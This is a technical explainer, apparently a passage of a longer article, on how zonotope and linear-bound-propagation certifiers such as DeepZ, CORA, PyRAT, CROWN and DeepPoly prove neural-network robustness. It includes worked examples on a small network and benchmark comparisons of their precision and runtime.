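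Larger networks therefore take longer to analyze, since they have more neurons to process and more symbols per neuron. A larger radius ε also adds symbols, because it makes more neurons unstable. On a DiffAI-trained ConvBig network for MNIST, DeepZ's average runtime rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 17 seconds at ε = 0.3. Sigmoid and tanh neurons get a new symbol whenever their input can vary at all, so the runtime on those networks hardly depends on ε.

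A certifier can limit the computation by merging symbols. The simplest sound way is to remove a group of symbols and give each neuron its own new symbol, whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients removed from that neuron. Each neuron keeps its range, but the neurons no longer share the removed symbols. Merging e₃ and e₄ in the example turns x₇ into 1 + e₁ + η₁ and x₈ into e₂ + η₂, and the range of x₇ + x₈ grows from [−2, 4] to [−3, 5]. This kind of merge saves computation only if it removes more symbols than the layer has neurons.

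Control engineers have studied such reductions since the 1990s, mostly for small problems. According to *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), the classic methods targeted zonotopes with at most about 100 dimensions, far fewer than the number of neurons in a large network layer.

### Accounting for rounding

The formulas so far assume exact arithmetic. For a ReLU with l = −2 and u = 1, both λ and μ equal 1/3, which a computer cannot store exactly. A tiny error in one coefficient could in principle make the enclosure miss a real output.

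To account for rounding errors, DeepZ stores every centre and coefficient as an interval. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so 1/3 is stored as the two neighbouring machine numbers on either side of it. All later calculations use interval arithmetic with the same outward rounding. The order in which a computer adds numbers can also change the result slightly, so DeepZ adds an error term to cover this. The resulting proofs are floating-point sound, but each coefficient takes two numbers to store.

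### CORA: batches, splitting and refinement

A single zonotope pass often fails to verify any inputs on networks trained without a certifier. Koller and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional MNIST network with TRADES, a method based on adversarial attacks. At ε = 0.1, the network classified 98.4% of the test images correctly and withstood a PGD attack on them, but a single zonotope pass verified none of them. When they trained the network with their own method, which rewards small output zonotopes, a single pass verified 95.9% of the test images on average.

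CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, handles harder networks with *branch and bound*, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each until all are decided. For ReLUs, its formula for the slope and error gives DeepZ's rule. For sigmoid and tanh, it uses a different slope, and Koller and colleagues prove that the resulting area is never larger than DeepZ's.

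Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, describe the loop:

1. Take input regions from a queue and push their zonotopes through the network, many at a time on a GPU.
2. Discard each region whose output zonotope contains no violation of the property.
3. For the others, choose the noise-symbol values that give an extreme point of the output zonotope in the direction of the violation. Read off the matching input and run the network on it. If the output violates the property, CORA has found a counterexample.
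4. Split each undecided region, shrink the parts, and put them back in the queue.

CORA can split an input at the middle of its range or an unstable neuron at zero. It chooses by estimating how strongly each option affects the size of the output zonotope. On the ACAS Xu networks, this method took 620 subproblems on average, compared with 8,580 for a simpler rule based on the gradient of the network's output.

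Shrinking, which the paper calls specification-driven input refinement, works because inputs and outputs share noise symbols. Suppose the task in the small network is to prove x₁₁ − x₁₂ > 0.5. DeepZ's bound of 0.25 is too weak. A violation would need

2.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375(e₃ + e₄ + e₅) ≤ 0.5

The three error symbols can lower the left side by at most 1.125, so a violation is possible only if 0.75e₁ ≤ −0.5, that is, e₁ ≤ −2/3. Since x₁ = e₁, every input with x₁ > −2/3 is already safe, and the certifier can discard it. A second pass over the remaining strip, with x₁ in [−1, −2/3], gives narrower ranges and tighter relaxations, which raise the lower bound to about 0.84. This proves the property without any splitting.

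Refinement reduced the average number of subproblems on ACAS Xu from 1,611 to 652, but the share of problems solved stayed at 99.5%. The average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds because each round took longer. On a set of 180 image-classification problems, refinement raised the share solved from 40% to 81%. The gain came from CORA finding 128 counterexamples instead of 54, while the number of proofs stayed at 18.

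CORA's refined regions have extra linear constraints on their noise symbols. To save memory between passes, the queue stores only a lower and an upper bound for each input, and the next pass starts from a fresh zonotope. Computing those bounds exactly would require solving two linear programs per dimension, so CORA approximates them with matrix operations. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, the approximation reduced the average time from 823 seconds to 1 second and barely changed the number of subproblems.

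### PyRAT: several domains at once

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, also combines zonotopes with branch and bound. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that by default it runs boxes alongside its other domains and intersects the results. The intersection removes the negative values that a zonotope can allow for a ReLU output. In the small network, the affine form for x₅ reaches −1, but its box is [0, 2].

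PyRAT lets the user set a maximum number of noise symbols and merges symbols to stay below it, using heuristics to pick which ones. It also avoids creating some symbols when it computes the maximum of two values, a and b. An earlier tool rewrote this maximum as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which can add three symbols. PyRAT uses ReLU(a − b) + b, which adds at most one.

For more precision, PyRAT offers *constrained zonotopes*, which keep DeepZ's formula but add the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each unstable ReLU, cutting the parallelogram down to the triangle. The range of a neuron is then no longer a simple sum. To bound it from below, PyRAT subtracts a non-negative multiple of each constraint from the neuron's affine form and takes the minimum of what remains. In the small network, the constraints include x₅ ≥ 0 and x₆ ≥ 0. Subtracting x₅ and x₆ from x₇ leaves x₇ − x₅ − x₆ = 0,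 so x₇ ≥ 0, which is the exact lower bound that DeepZ did not find. In larger networks, PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so stopping the search early can only make the bound looser.

*Hybrid zonotopes* also include symbols that can only be −1 or 1. They represent every ReLU exactly, but computing a bound requires a mixed-integer solver, which has to search through combinations of those values.

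Lemesle and colleagues compared the options on 186 ACAS Xu properties, with five inputs each, and on 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-100 image classifier with 2.5 million parameters. The time limit per property was 116 seconds for ACAS Xu and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100.

| PyRAT configuration | ACAS Xu: proved of 186 | CIFAR-100: proved of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes | 42 | 8 |
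| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 133 | not reported |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 138 | 8 |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting ReLUs | 83 | 32 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 22 | 0 (all timed out) |

At least 47 of the ACAS Xu properties are false, so 138 proofs is close to the maximum. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a few cuts make each region much smaller. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of one changes very little, so splitting inputs proved no additional properties there. Splitting a ReLU helps more on these images because the sign of its input depends on many pixels. Even so, PyRAT left 56 of the 100 image properties undecided, and Lemesle and colleagues attribute its weakness on such problems partly to how it chooses which ReLU to split.

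PyRAT's proofs account for floating-point rounding only on a CPU, because PyRAT cannot control the direction of rounding on a GPU. The CIFAR-100 runs used a GPU, so the 32 image proofs are guaranteed only for exact arithmetic.

Both tools remain in active use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* ranks PyRAT third and CORA sixth (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The runner-up, Vibecheck, also uses zonotopes among other methods. Claude Code wrote it over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University. For the competition, PyRAT's developers extended it to properties that involve several networks or inputs at once, where shared noise symbols can record how the inputs and networks are related.

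## How do linear-approximation certifiers work?

Linear-approximation certifiers store only two linear bounds for each neuron, a lower and an upper one, written in terms of earlier neurons. They find a neuron's range by back-substitution, which works backward from the neuron's formula, replacing the neurons in it with their bounds, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. Zonotope certifiers instead propagate a zonotope forward through the network, and every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol that all later layers must include.

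Three certifiers of this kind appeared within a year. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised it to CROWN, and Singh and colleagues built DeepPoly. On ReLU networks, the three differ only in the slope of one line. Newer papers call the family "bound propagation". According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such methods now scale to networks with millions of neurons.

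### Two lines around each ReLU

Weighted sums and stable ReLUs need no approximation, because their formulas serve as both the lower and the upper bound. For an unstable ReLU y = ReLU(x), with x between l < 0 and u > 0, all three certifiers use the same upper line, which joins the two ends of the graph:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The lower bound is y ≥ λx, which is sound for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Fast-Lin uses λ = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one and gives the same parallelogram as DeepZ. CROWN and DeepPoly set λ to 0 or 1, whichever makes the area between the two lines smaller.

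Slopes between 0 and 1 can never give a smaller area than the better of the two ends. The area between the lines is

½[−ul + λl² + (1 − λ)u²]

The term −ul/2 is the area of the tightest triangle, and the other two terms measure the gap between the lower line and the ReLU to the left and right of zero. The total area is linear in λ, so it is smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. Slope 0 gives an area of u(u − l)/2 and slope 1 gives −l(u − l)/2, so slope 1 is better when the range extends further above zero than below it. For the range [−1, 3], the area is 2 with slope 1, 3 with Fast-Lin's parallel line and 6 with slope 0. A zonotope cannot combine slope 0 or 1 with this upper line, because its two lines must be parallel.

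The triangle is tighter still, with an area of 1.5, but it needs both lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. DeepPoly keeps only one, because keeping two per ReLU would cause the exponential growth that makes general polyhedra impractical.

### Back-substitution on the small network

The sign of each coefficient determines which bound to substitute. To bound 2a − 3b from above, a certifier replaces a with its upper bound and b with its lower bound, because the expression is largest when a is large and b is small. To bound it from below, the certifier does the reverse.

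In the small network, x₃ and x₄ both range over [−2, 2]. Slopes 0 and 1 then give equal areas, and DeepPoly takes 0. Its bounds for the first two ReLUs are

0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1

The next neuron is x₇ = x₅ + x₆. Both coefficients are positive, so its upper bound uses the upper lines for x₅ and x₆, which gives x₇ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2. Substituting x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂ cancels x₂ and leaves x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Interval propagation gave 4, and the true maximum is 2. The lower bound is 0, so the ReLU after x₇ is stable and x₉ = x₇.

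In x₈ = x₅ − x₆, x₆ is subtracted, so the upper bound uses the upper line of x₅ and the lower line of x₆. This gives x₈ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1, which is at most 2. Since x₈ ranges over [−2, 2], its ReLU output x₁₀ satisfies 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1.

The upper bound on the output x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 goes through every layer:

1. Replace x₉ and x₁₀ with their upper bounds: x₁₁ ≤ x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2.
2. Insert the formulas for x₇ and x₈ and collect terms: x₁₁ ≤ 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2.
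3. Both coefficients are positive, so use both upper lines: x₁₁ ≤ 0.75x₃ + 0.25x₄ + 4.
4. Insert the formulas for x₃ and x₄: x₁₁ ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4, which is at most 5.5.

In step 2, x₆ appears with coefficient 1 through x₇ and −0.5 through x₈. The certifier has to add these coefficients before it checks the sign. Bounding the two occurrences separately would still be sound, but would give 6 instead of 5.5. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) emphasize in their derivation that the relevant sign is that of the accumulated coefficient, not the original weight.

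| Variable | Lower bound in the inputs | Upper bound in the inputs | Range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₅ | 0 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | 0 | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇, x₉ | 0 | x₁ + 2 | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x₈ | −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₁₀, x₁₂ | 0 | 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.5 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ | 1 | x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
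| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | 1 | x₁ + 3 | [1, 4] | [1, 3] |

The output ranges still overlap, so DeepPoly bounds the difference x₁₁ − x₁₂ directly by back-substitution. The x₁₀ terms cancel, leaving x₉ + 1 = x₇ + 1, which is at least 1. This lower bound is the exact minimum, while DeepZ's is 0.25.

On a real network, the certifier treats all the coefficients of a layer at once. Suppose the current formula is a·ReLU(z) + c, where z = Wy + b is a layer's vector of weighted sums. Substitution turns it into (a ∘ s)·Wy plus a new constant, where s lists the slopes of the chosen lines and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. At the inputs, the formula has the form a·x + c, and its minimum over an L∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is

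a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|)

No step needs an optimisation solver. Substitution greedily takes the worst case for each neuron without checking whether they can all occur together. Solving a linear program over the bounds can give a tighter result but takes much longer. Weng and colleagues compared the two approaches by the largest radius ε they could certify, found by binary search. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.031 in 0.16 seconds per image, while a linear-programming baseline certified 0.034 in 21 seconds.

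### Why Fast-Lin matches DeepZ

Fast-Lin and DeepZ use the same parallel lines and compute the same bounds, but DeepZ works forward from the input and Fast-Lin works backward from the output. Both replace an unstable ReLU with λx plus an error between 0 and −ul/(u − l). DeepZ represents the error with a new noise symbol and, when it needs a lower bound, sets that symbol to −1 or 1 according to the sign of its coefficient. Fast-Lin uses the same sign to choose between the lower line, where the error is 0, and the upper line, where the error is at its maximum. Both lines have slope λ, so the choice affects only the constant. The two methods therefore compute the same ranges in one layer and use the same lines in the next.

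The small network confirms this. DeepZ's form for x₁₁ − x₁₂ was 2.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375(e₃ + e₄ + e₅). Setting e₃, e₄ and e₅ to −1 gives the lower bound 1 + 0.75e₁. Working backward with the parallel lines, Fast-Lin gets x₉ + 1 ≥ 0.75x₇ + 1 ≥ 0.75x₁ + 1. Since x₁ = e₁, the two bounds are identical, with a minimum of 0.25.

Singh and colleagues also found that DeepZ and Fast-Lin had identical precision in their experiments. Unlike the version of Fast-Lin they tested, DeepZ accounts for rounding errors and handles convolutional networks.

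A third method, from Wong and Kolter (2018), relaxes the verification problem to a linear program and bounds it through its dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound. Weng and colleagues note that for one choice of dual variables, this method computes layer bounds in the same way as theirs. They had chosen parallel lines for speed, while Wong and Kolter gave a quite different justification.

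### Why CROWN matches DeepPoly

CROWN was developed in machine learning as an extension of Fast-Lin to other activation functions. DeepPoly comes from program analysis, and its paper defines an abstract domain and proves each transformer sound. On ReLU networks, both methods use the same upper line, the same two candidate slopes, the same area criterion and the same sign rule. Salman and colleagues put both into one framework with Fast-Lin and DeepZ, and Müller and colleagues also treat full CROWN and DeepPoly as equally precise.

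Despite their similarities, DeepPoly and CROWN differ in their arithmetic and in the lines they use to bound sigmoid and tanh. DeepPoly stores its coefficients as intervals so that its proofs hold despite floating-point rounding errors, whereas CROWN uses ordinary rounded numbers. For sigmoid and tanh, when the input range crosses zero, CROWN uses binary search to find a line that passes through one end of the curve and is tangent to it elsewhere. DeepPoly uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, which needs no search.

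Even for ReLUs, the papers differ slightly in how they break ties. When u = −l, DeepPoly uses a lower line with slope 0, while the rule in the CROWN paper gives slope 1. Trained weights will almost never produce an exact tie, but the small network has three. With slope 1, the lower bounds become x₅ ≥ x₃ and x₆ ≥ x₄, so x₇ ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. The ReLU after x₇ is then unstable with range [−2, 3], and its lower line also has slope 1. The final bound is x₁₁ − x₁₂ ≥ 2x₁ + 1 ≥ −1, so the proof fails.

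### When a slope of 0 or 1 loses

As with DeepZ's rule, choosing the smallest area around a ReLU does not always give the best bound at the output. Let x range over [−1, 1], and suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x) − 0.5x. (A network can do this by passing x + 1 through a stable neuron.) The true value is |x|/2, which is never negative.

- With slope 0, the lower bound is −0.5x, which falls to −0.5.
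- With slope 1, it is 0.5x, which also falls to −0.5.
- With the parallel line, λ = 0.5, the terms cancel and the lower bound is exactly 0.

A larger slope preserves more of the dependence on x, which helps if x cancels later. A slope of 0 removes that dependence but preserves the fact that a ReLU output is never negative. The better choice depends on the later weights.

The parallel line can also give a tighter bound on an ordinary robustness property. Adding 0.1 to both x₃ and x₄ in the small network makes each range over [−1.9, 2.1]. Slope 1 then gives the smaller area, so CROWN and DeepPoly both choose it, and their lower bound on x₁₁ − x₁₂ is −0.8. Fast-Lin and DeepZ get a lower bound of about 0.27, which proves the property.

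This failure is easy to repair. Müller and colleagues describe a version of back-substitution that also computes a bound from the neurons' numerical ranges at each layer on the way to the input, and keeps the best bound. If the ranges for x₅ and x₆ have lower bounds of 0, then x₅ + x₆ + 1 is at least 1 and the proof succeeds. The rule in the DeepPoly paper does not produce these lower bounds, because with slope 1 it stores l as the ReLU's lower bound. Singh and colleagues chose l so that each stored range contains every value the linear bounds allow.

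On average, CROWN's adaptive slopes still certify larger radii than Fast-Lin's parallel line. In the CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 test images, with one randomly chosen wrong label per image. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the mean certified L∞ radius rose from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN. On a seven-layer CIFAR10 network of the same width, it rose from 0.0013 to 0.0017, a gain of 26%, though 0.0017 is less than half of one brightness step.

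Linear bounds can also be much worse than plain intervals. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained four-layer convolutional networks with interval propagation and then certified them in three ways. They report the verified error, which is the share of test images for which the certifier does not prove that every input in the ball gets the correct label.

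| Network and radius | Intervals | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 10.7% | 65.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR10, ε = 8/255 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 91.4% |

Wong and Kolter's bounds are the same as Fast-Lin's, so the adaptive slopes helped here too, but both methods did worse than intervals. The lower lines are probably the reason, since any slope above 0 allows negative ReLU outputs, while intervals cut them off at zero. These networks had also learned weights that suit intervals. The result does not apply to normally trained networks, where intervals are usually far too loose.

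Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a certifier can also search for the one that gives the best final bound, as the later method α-CROWN does.

### What back-substitution costs

The lines around a ReLU depend on l and u, the lower and upper bounds on its input. The certifier needs these *intermediate bounds* for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output, so it computes them one layer at a time. The layer 1 bounds follow directly from the inputs. They determine the lines for the first ReLUs, which the certifier uses to bound layer 2 by back-substitution. It continues forward through the network in this way, starting a new backward substitution from each layer.

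Most of the work lies in these hidden layers. Take a network with n layers of N neurons each:

1. The formulas for all N neurons of one layer form an N × N matrix of coefficients.
2. Moving them back by one layer multiplies this matrix by an N × N weight matrix, which takes N³ multiplications with the ordinary method.
3. Layer k needs k − 1 such steps to reach the first layer's weights.
4. Adding up 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) steps gives n(n − 1)/2, so the total is about n²N³/2 multiplications, or on the order of n²N³.

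Running the network once takes about nN² multiplications, so certification takes on the order of nN times as much work. For six layers of 500 neurons, counting the input as another layer of 500, back-substitution needs 15 × 500³, or about 1.9 billion, multiplications, compared with 1.5 million for one run. Doubling the width multiplies the work by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four. Convolutional layers need less work because most of the coefficients are zero, but only if the program skips the zeros.

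CROWN and DeepPoly need about twice this amount. In Fast-Lin, the lower and upper bounds share one coefficient matrix because the two lines are parallel, so the slope is the same whichever line the sign selects. CROWN and DeepPoly allow different slopes, so each bound needs its own matrix. The times measured in the CROWN paper roughly fit this estimate. For the L∞ radii above, the average time rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds on the MNIST network and from 9 to 17 seconds on the CIFAR10 network.

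The hidden layers also offer the most room to reduce computation. Singh and colleagues point out that DeepPoly could stop a substitution at an earlier layer and insert the numerical ranges there, or do the full substitution only for selected neurons. Either change keeps the bounds sound but makes them looser.

### CROWN-IBP's shortcut

CROWN-IBP takes this idea to its limit. It gets the ranges of all hidden neurons from interval bound propagation, then back-substitutes only once, from the output:

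1. Push intervals forward through the network.
2. Use the resulting l and u to draw CROWN's lines around each unstable ReLU.
3. Start from the differences between the correct label and the others, and back-substitute to the input.

With ten labels, the coefficient matrix has nine rows instead of N. In the notation above, with m labels, the work falls from order n²N³ to order nN²m. For six layers of 500 neurons, the backward pass takes about 14 million multiplications, less than a hundredth of the full amount. The saving shrinks as the number of labels grows. Starting from a small output layer also suits GPUs, because each step back through a convolutional layer becomes a transposed convolution, which standard GPU software provides.

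Computing the ranges with intervals makes the lines looser. For example, full back-substitution might find that a neuron's input lies in [−1, 3], while intervals give only [−3, 5]. At x = 0, where the ReLU returns 0, the upper line is at 0.75 with the tighter range and 1.875 with the looser one. Intervals also leave more neurons unstable, and the single backward pass cannot undo the looseness that builds up with depth. On the small network, the shortcut doesn't change the final lower bound, which is still 1 with slope 0 at the ties. Intervals give x₇ a range of [0, 4] instead of [0, 3], but its ReLU is stable either way.

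Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP for training, where a certifier must compute bounds for every image repeatedly and full CROWN would be too slow. Their training objective uses a weighted average of the interval and CROWN-IBP bounds. In most runs, they started with all the weight on the CROWN-IBP bounds and gradually moved it to the interval bounds, which are very loose early on and make training unstable. The best MNIST network trained this way had a verified error of 7.0% at ε = 0.3, compared with 8.2% for earlier interval training. Interval bounds alone were enough to certify this network, because training had made them tight.

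## Which certifier proves more on the same network, and how long does it take?

In the direct comparisons on CPUs, most of them from 2018 and 2019, DeepPoly proved the most overall, followed by DeepZ and Fast-Lin, which tied, and then AI2. CROWN certified larger radii than Fast-Lin and should match DeepPoly on ReLU networks, since CROWN and DeepPoly use nearly the same bounds. DeepPoly was faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks but 3 to 10 times slower on large convolutional ones. Müller and colleagues have since moved DeepPoly's method to GPUs, so these runtimes are out of date, but the differences in precision still apply because they come from the relaxations.

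| Certifier | Relaxation of an unstable ReLU | Direction | Supported in the original paper | Floating-point sound | Precision | Runtime on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | General-purpose meet and join | Forward | Fully connected, convolutional, max pooling; ReLU | Not reported in these tests | Lowest | Slowest on the small test network |
| DeepZ | Parallelogram | Forward | Fully connected, convolutional, residual; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Yes | Same as Fast-Lin | 5 s on MNIST ConvBig at ε = 0.1 |
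| Fast-Lin | Parallelogram | Backward | Fully connected; ReLU | No | Same as DeepZ | DeepZ up to 2.5 times faster |
| CROWN | Lower line of slope 0 or 1 | Backward | Fully connected; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, arctan | No | Mean radius 21–26% larger than Fast-Lin's | About twice Fast-Lin's |
| DeepPoly | Lower line of slope 0 or 1 | Backward | Fully connected, convolutional, max pooling; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Yes | Highest in most tests | 50 s on MNIST ConvBig at ε = 0.1 |

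### Four certifiers on one small network

Singh and colleagues first tested DeepZ against AI2 and Fast-Lin on FFNNSmall, a fully connected MNIST network with 610 neurons. They used the first 100 test images, six radii from 0.005 to 0.03, a 3.3 GHz desktop processor and a limit of ten minutes per run. DeepZ and Fast-Lin have identical bounds, so they proved the same share of properties, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 proved a much smaller share and took longer. A fourth certifier, based on duality, timed out on every run.

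Singh and colleagues ran a similar test in the DeepPoly paper, with DeepPoly included and every program limited to one thread. DeepPoly proved the most and was the fastest.

DeepPoly's speed advantage over Fast-Lin is surprising, because CROWN does almost the same calculation as DeepPoly but took about twice as long as Fast-Lin. The advantage probably comes from DeepPoly's code. Both DeepPoly and DeepZ run on ELINA, a library that their developers optimised for this kind of analysis.

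Singh and colleagues also ran AI2 with ELINA's zonotopes instead of the Apron library that Gehr and colleagues had used. AI2 is no longer used as a baseline. The developers of ETH Zurich's *ERAN* ask researchers to compare against ERAN instead.

### Large convolutional networks

Singh and colleagues also ran a parallel version of DeepZ on networks of up to 88,500 neurons, using a 14-core server processor and the same ten-minute limit. They later ran DeepPoly on the same networks except Skip, which has two convolutional branches that join near the output. The table gives the share of properties proved and the mean time per image.

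| Network | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| MNIST Skip | 0.1 | 95% | not run | 29 s | not run |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
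| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

Neuron count predicts these runtimes poorly. ConvSuper has about 2.6 times as many neurons as the MNIST ConvBig, but DeepZ took 27 times as long on it at the same radius. DeepPoly took 400 seconds per image on ConvSuper, or about 11 hours for 100 images.

Singh and colleagues say DeepPoly is slower here because convolutional layers have many zero coefficients, which DeepZ's zonotopes exploit better than DeepPoly's linear bounds. On the MNIST ConvBig network, DeepPoly took 10 times as long as DeepZ at ε = 0.1 but 5 times as long at ε = 0.3, because DeepZ needs more noise symbols as ε grows.

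The percentages are based on few images. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which presents a later certifier built on DeepPoly, lists 95 candidates among the first 100 images for a ConvBig and 99 for a ConvSuper. If the ConvBig in the DeepPoly paper also had 95, then DeepPoly proved 41 images and DeepZ 35 at ε = 0.3, and DeepZ led by one image at ε = 0.2. With 95 images and a share near 40%, the usual margin of error is about ten percentage points. The comparison between the two certifiers is more reliable than that margin suggests because both ran on the same images, but Singh and colleagues do not report whether DeepPoly proved every image that DeepZ did.

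All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which makes bounds tight. The DeepZ and DeepPoly papers report no results for these large networks with normal or PGD training, so the 97% on ConvSuper shows that DeepZ can process 88,500 neurons, but not that it could prove much about an ordinary network of that size.

### Where DeepPoly pulls ahead

The gap is much wider on fully connected networks without special training. DeepPoly and DeepZ both ran in parallel on the desktop processor, again on the first 100 images.

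| Network | Neurons | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepPoly's largest speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | 4× |
| MNIST FFNNBig | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | 2.5× |
| CIFAR10 FFNNSmall | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% | 7× |
| CIFAR10 FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% | 5× |
| CIFAR10 FFNNBig | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | 4.5× |

DeepPoly leads by 20 to 23 percentage points on all five networks, which is too large and too consistent to blame on the choice of images. The radii are small, though. On CIFAR10, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step. (The FFNNBig in the DeepZ paper is another network, with six layers of 500 neurons, so its results do not belong in this comparison.)

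On the small convolutional networks, DeepPoly proved more than DeepZ only at larger radii. With DiffAI training on MNIST, DeepZ proved slightly more up to ε = 0.10, but at ε = 0.12 DeepZ proved 53% and DeepPoly 70%. On the CIFAR10 version, DeepZ was slightly ahead at ε = 0.008 and DeepPoly was ahead at ε = 0.012. These results, and the ConvBig result at ε = 0.2, contradict the DeepPoly paper's claim that DeepPoly is always more precise than its competitors on these benchmarks.

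The pattern makes sense, because the certifiers differ only at unstable neurons, which become more common as ε grows.

The areas of the two relaxations show how much DeepPoly can gain at one neuron. For an input range [l, u] that contains zero, DeepPoly's area divided by DeepZ's is

(u − l) / (2·max(u, −l))

The ratio of DeepPoly's area to DeepZ's at a neuron is 1 when the input range is symmetric about zero. It is 2/3 for the range [−1, 3] and approaches 1/2 as the range becomes more asymmetric. Larger differences at the output must accumulate across layers. A smaller area can still give a worse final bound, which is probably why DeepZ sometimes does better than DeepPoly.

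The largest gaps appeared on networks without ReLUs. On a PGD-trained MNIST network with tanh neurons, DeepZ proved 1% of the properties at ε = 0.015 and DeepPoly proved 94%. On a similar sigmoid network at ε = 0.03, DeepZ proved 23% and DeepPoly proved 80%. Both certifiers use different rules for tanh and sigmoid than for ReLU, so these results are weak evidence about ReLU networks.

### CROWN against Fast-Lin

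Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on networks, test images and target labels from the Fast-Lin work, running both methods on one thread of a 2.0 GHz cloud processor. CROWN's average certified radius was 19% to 21% larger on MNIST and 26% larger on CIFAR10, whether they measured the change to the image in the L∞, L1 or L2 norm.

CROWN also handled a CIFAR10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, which has over 10,000 neurons. It averaged 49 seconds per image and certified a mean radius of 0.0011, less than a third of a brightness step.

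These radii and runtimes are hard to compare with the DeepPoly results. An average radius does not determine how many images are certified at a given ε. Each radius also rules out only one wrong label, and a radius that ruled out all of them would usually be smaller. The runtimes were measured on a single thread, on a slower processor than the one Singh and colleagues used.

### Tests by other groups

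So far, every comparison comes from people who developed one of the certifiers. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) criticises researchers for testing on few networks, often ones created to evaluate their own method, and for choosing baselines without clear reasons. Singh and colleagues partly avoid this in the DeepPoly paper by taking their fully connected architectures from the AI2 and Fast-Lin papers and their convolutional ones from the DiffAI paper, but the AI2, DiffAI and DeepPoly papers share authors.

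In König's own experiments with complete verifiers, at least one of five CPU verifiers decided 1,913 of 2,500 properties of MNIST ReLU networks, but only 42 were decided by all five. A small set of problems could therefore make almost any of the five look best, depending on which problems were chosen.

*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, compares zonotope and DeepPoly analyses with its own star-set method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Star sets, like PyRAT's constrained zonotopes, can represent the full triangle around a ReLU. The test covered 17 pairs of a network and a safety property, and the property holds in every pair.

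| Method | Proved of 17 | Time per property, one core |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope, as in DeepZ | 5 | 0.05–0.10 s |
| DeepPoly | 6 | 5.3–6.4 s |
| Star sets | 16 | 5.5–13.8 s |
| Reluplex (complete) | 17 | 42–5,986 s |

The networks have only 300 hidden neurons, so small size alone does not make a network easy to certify.

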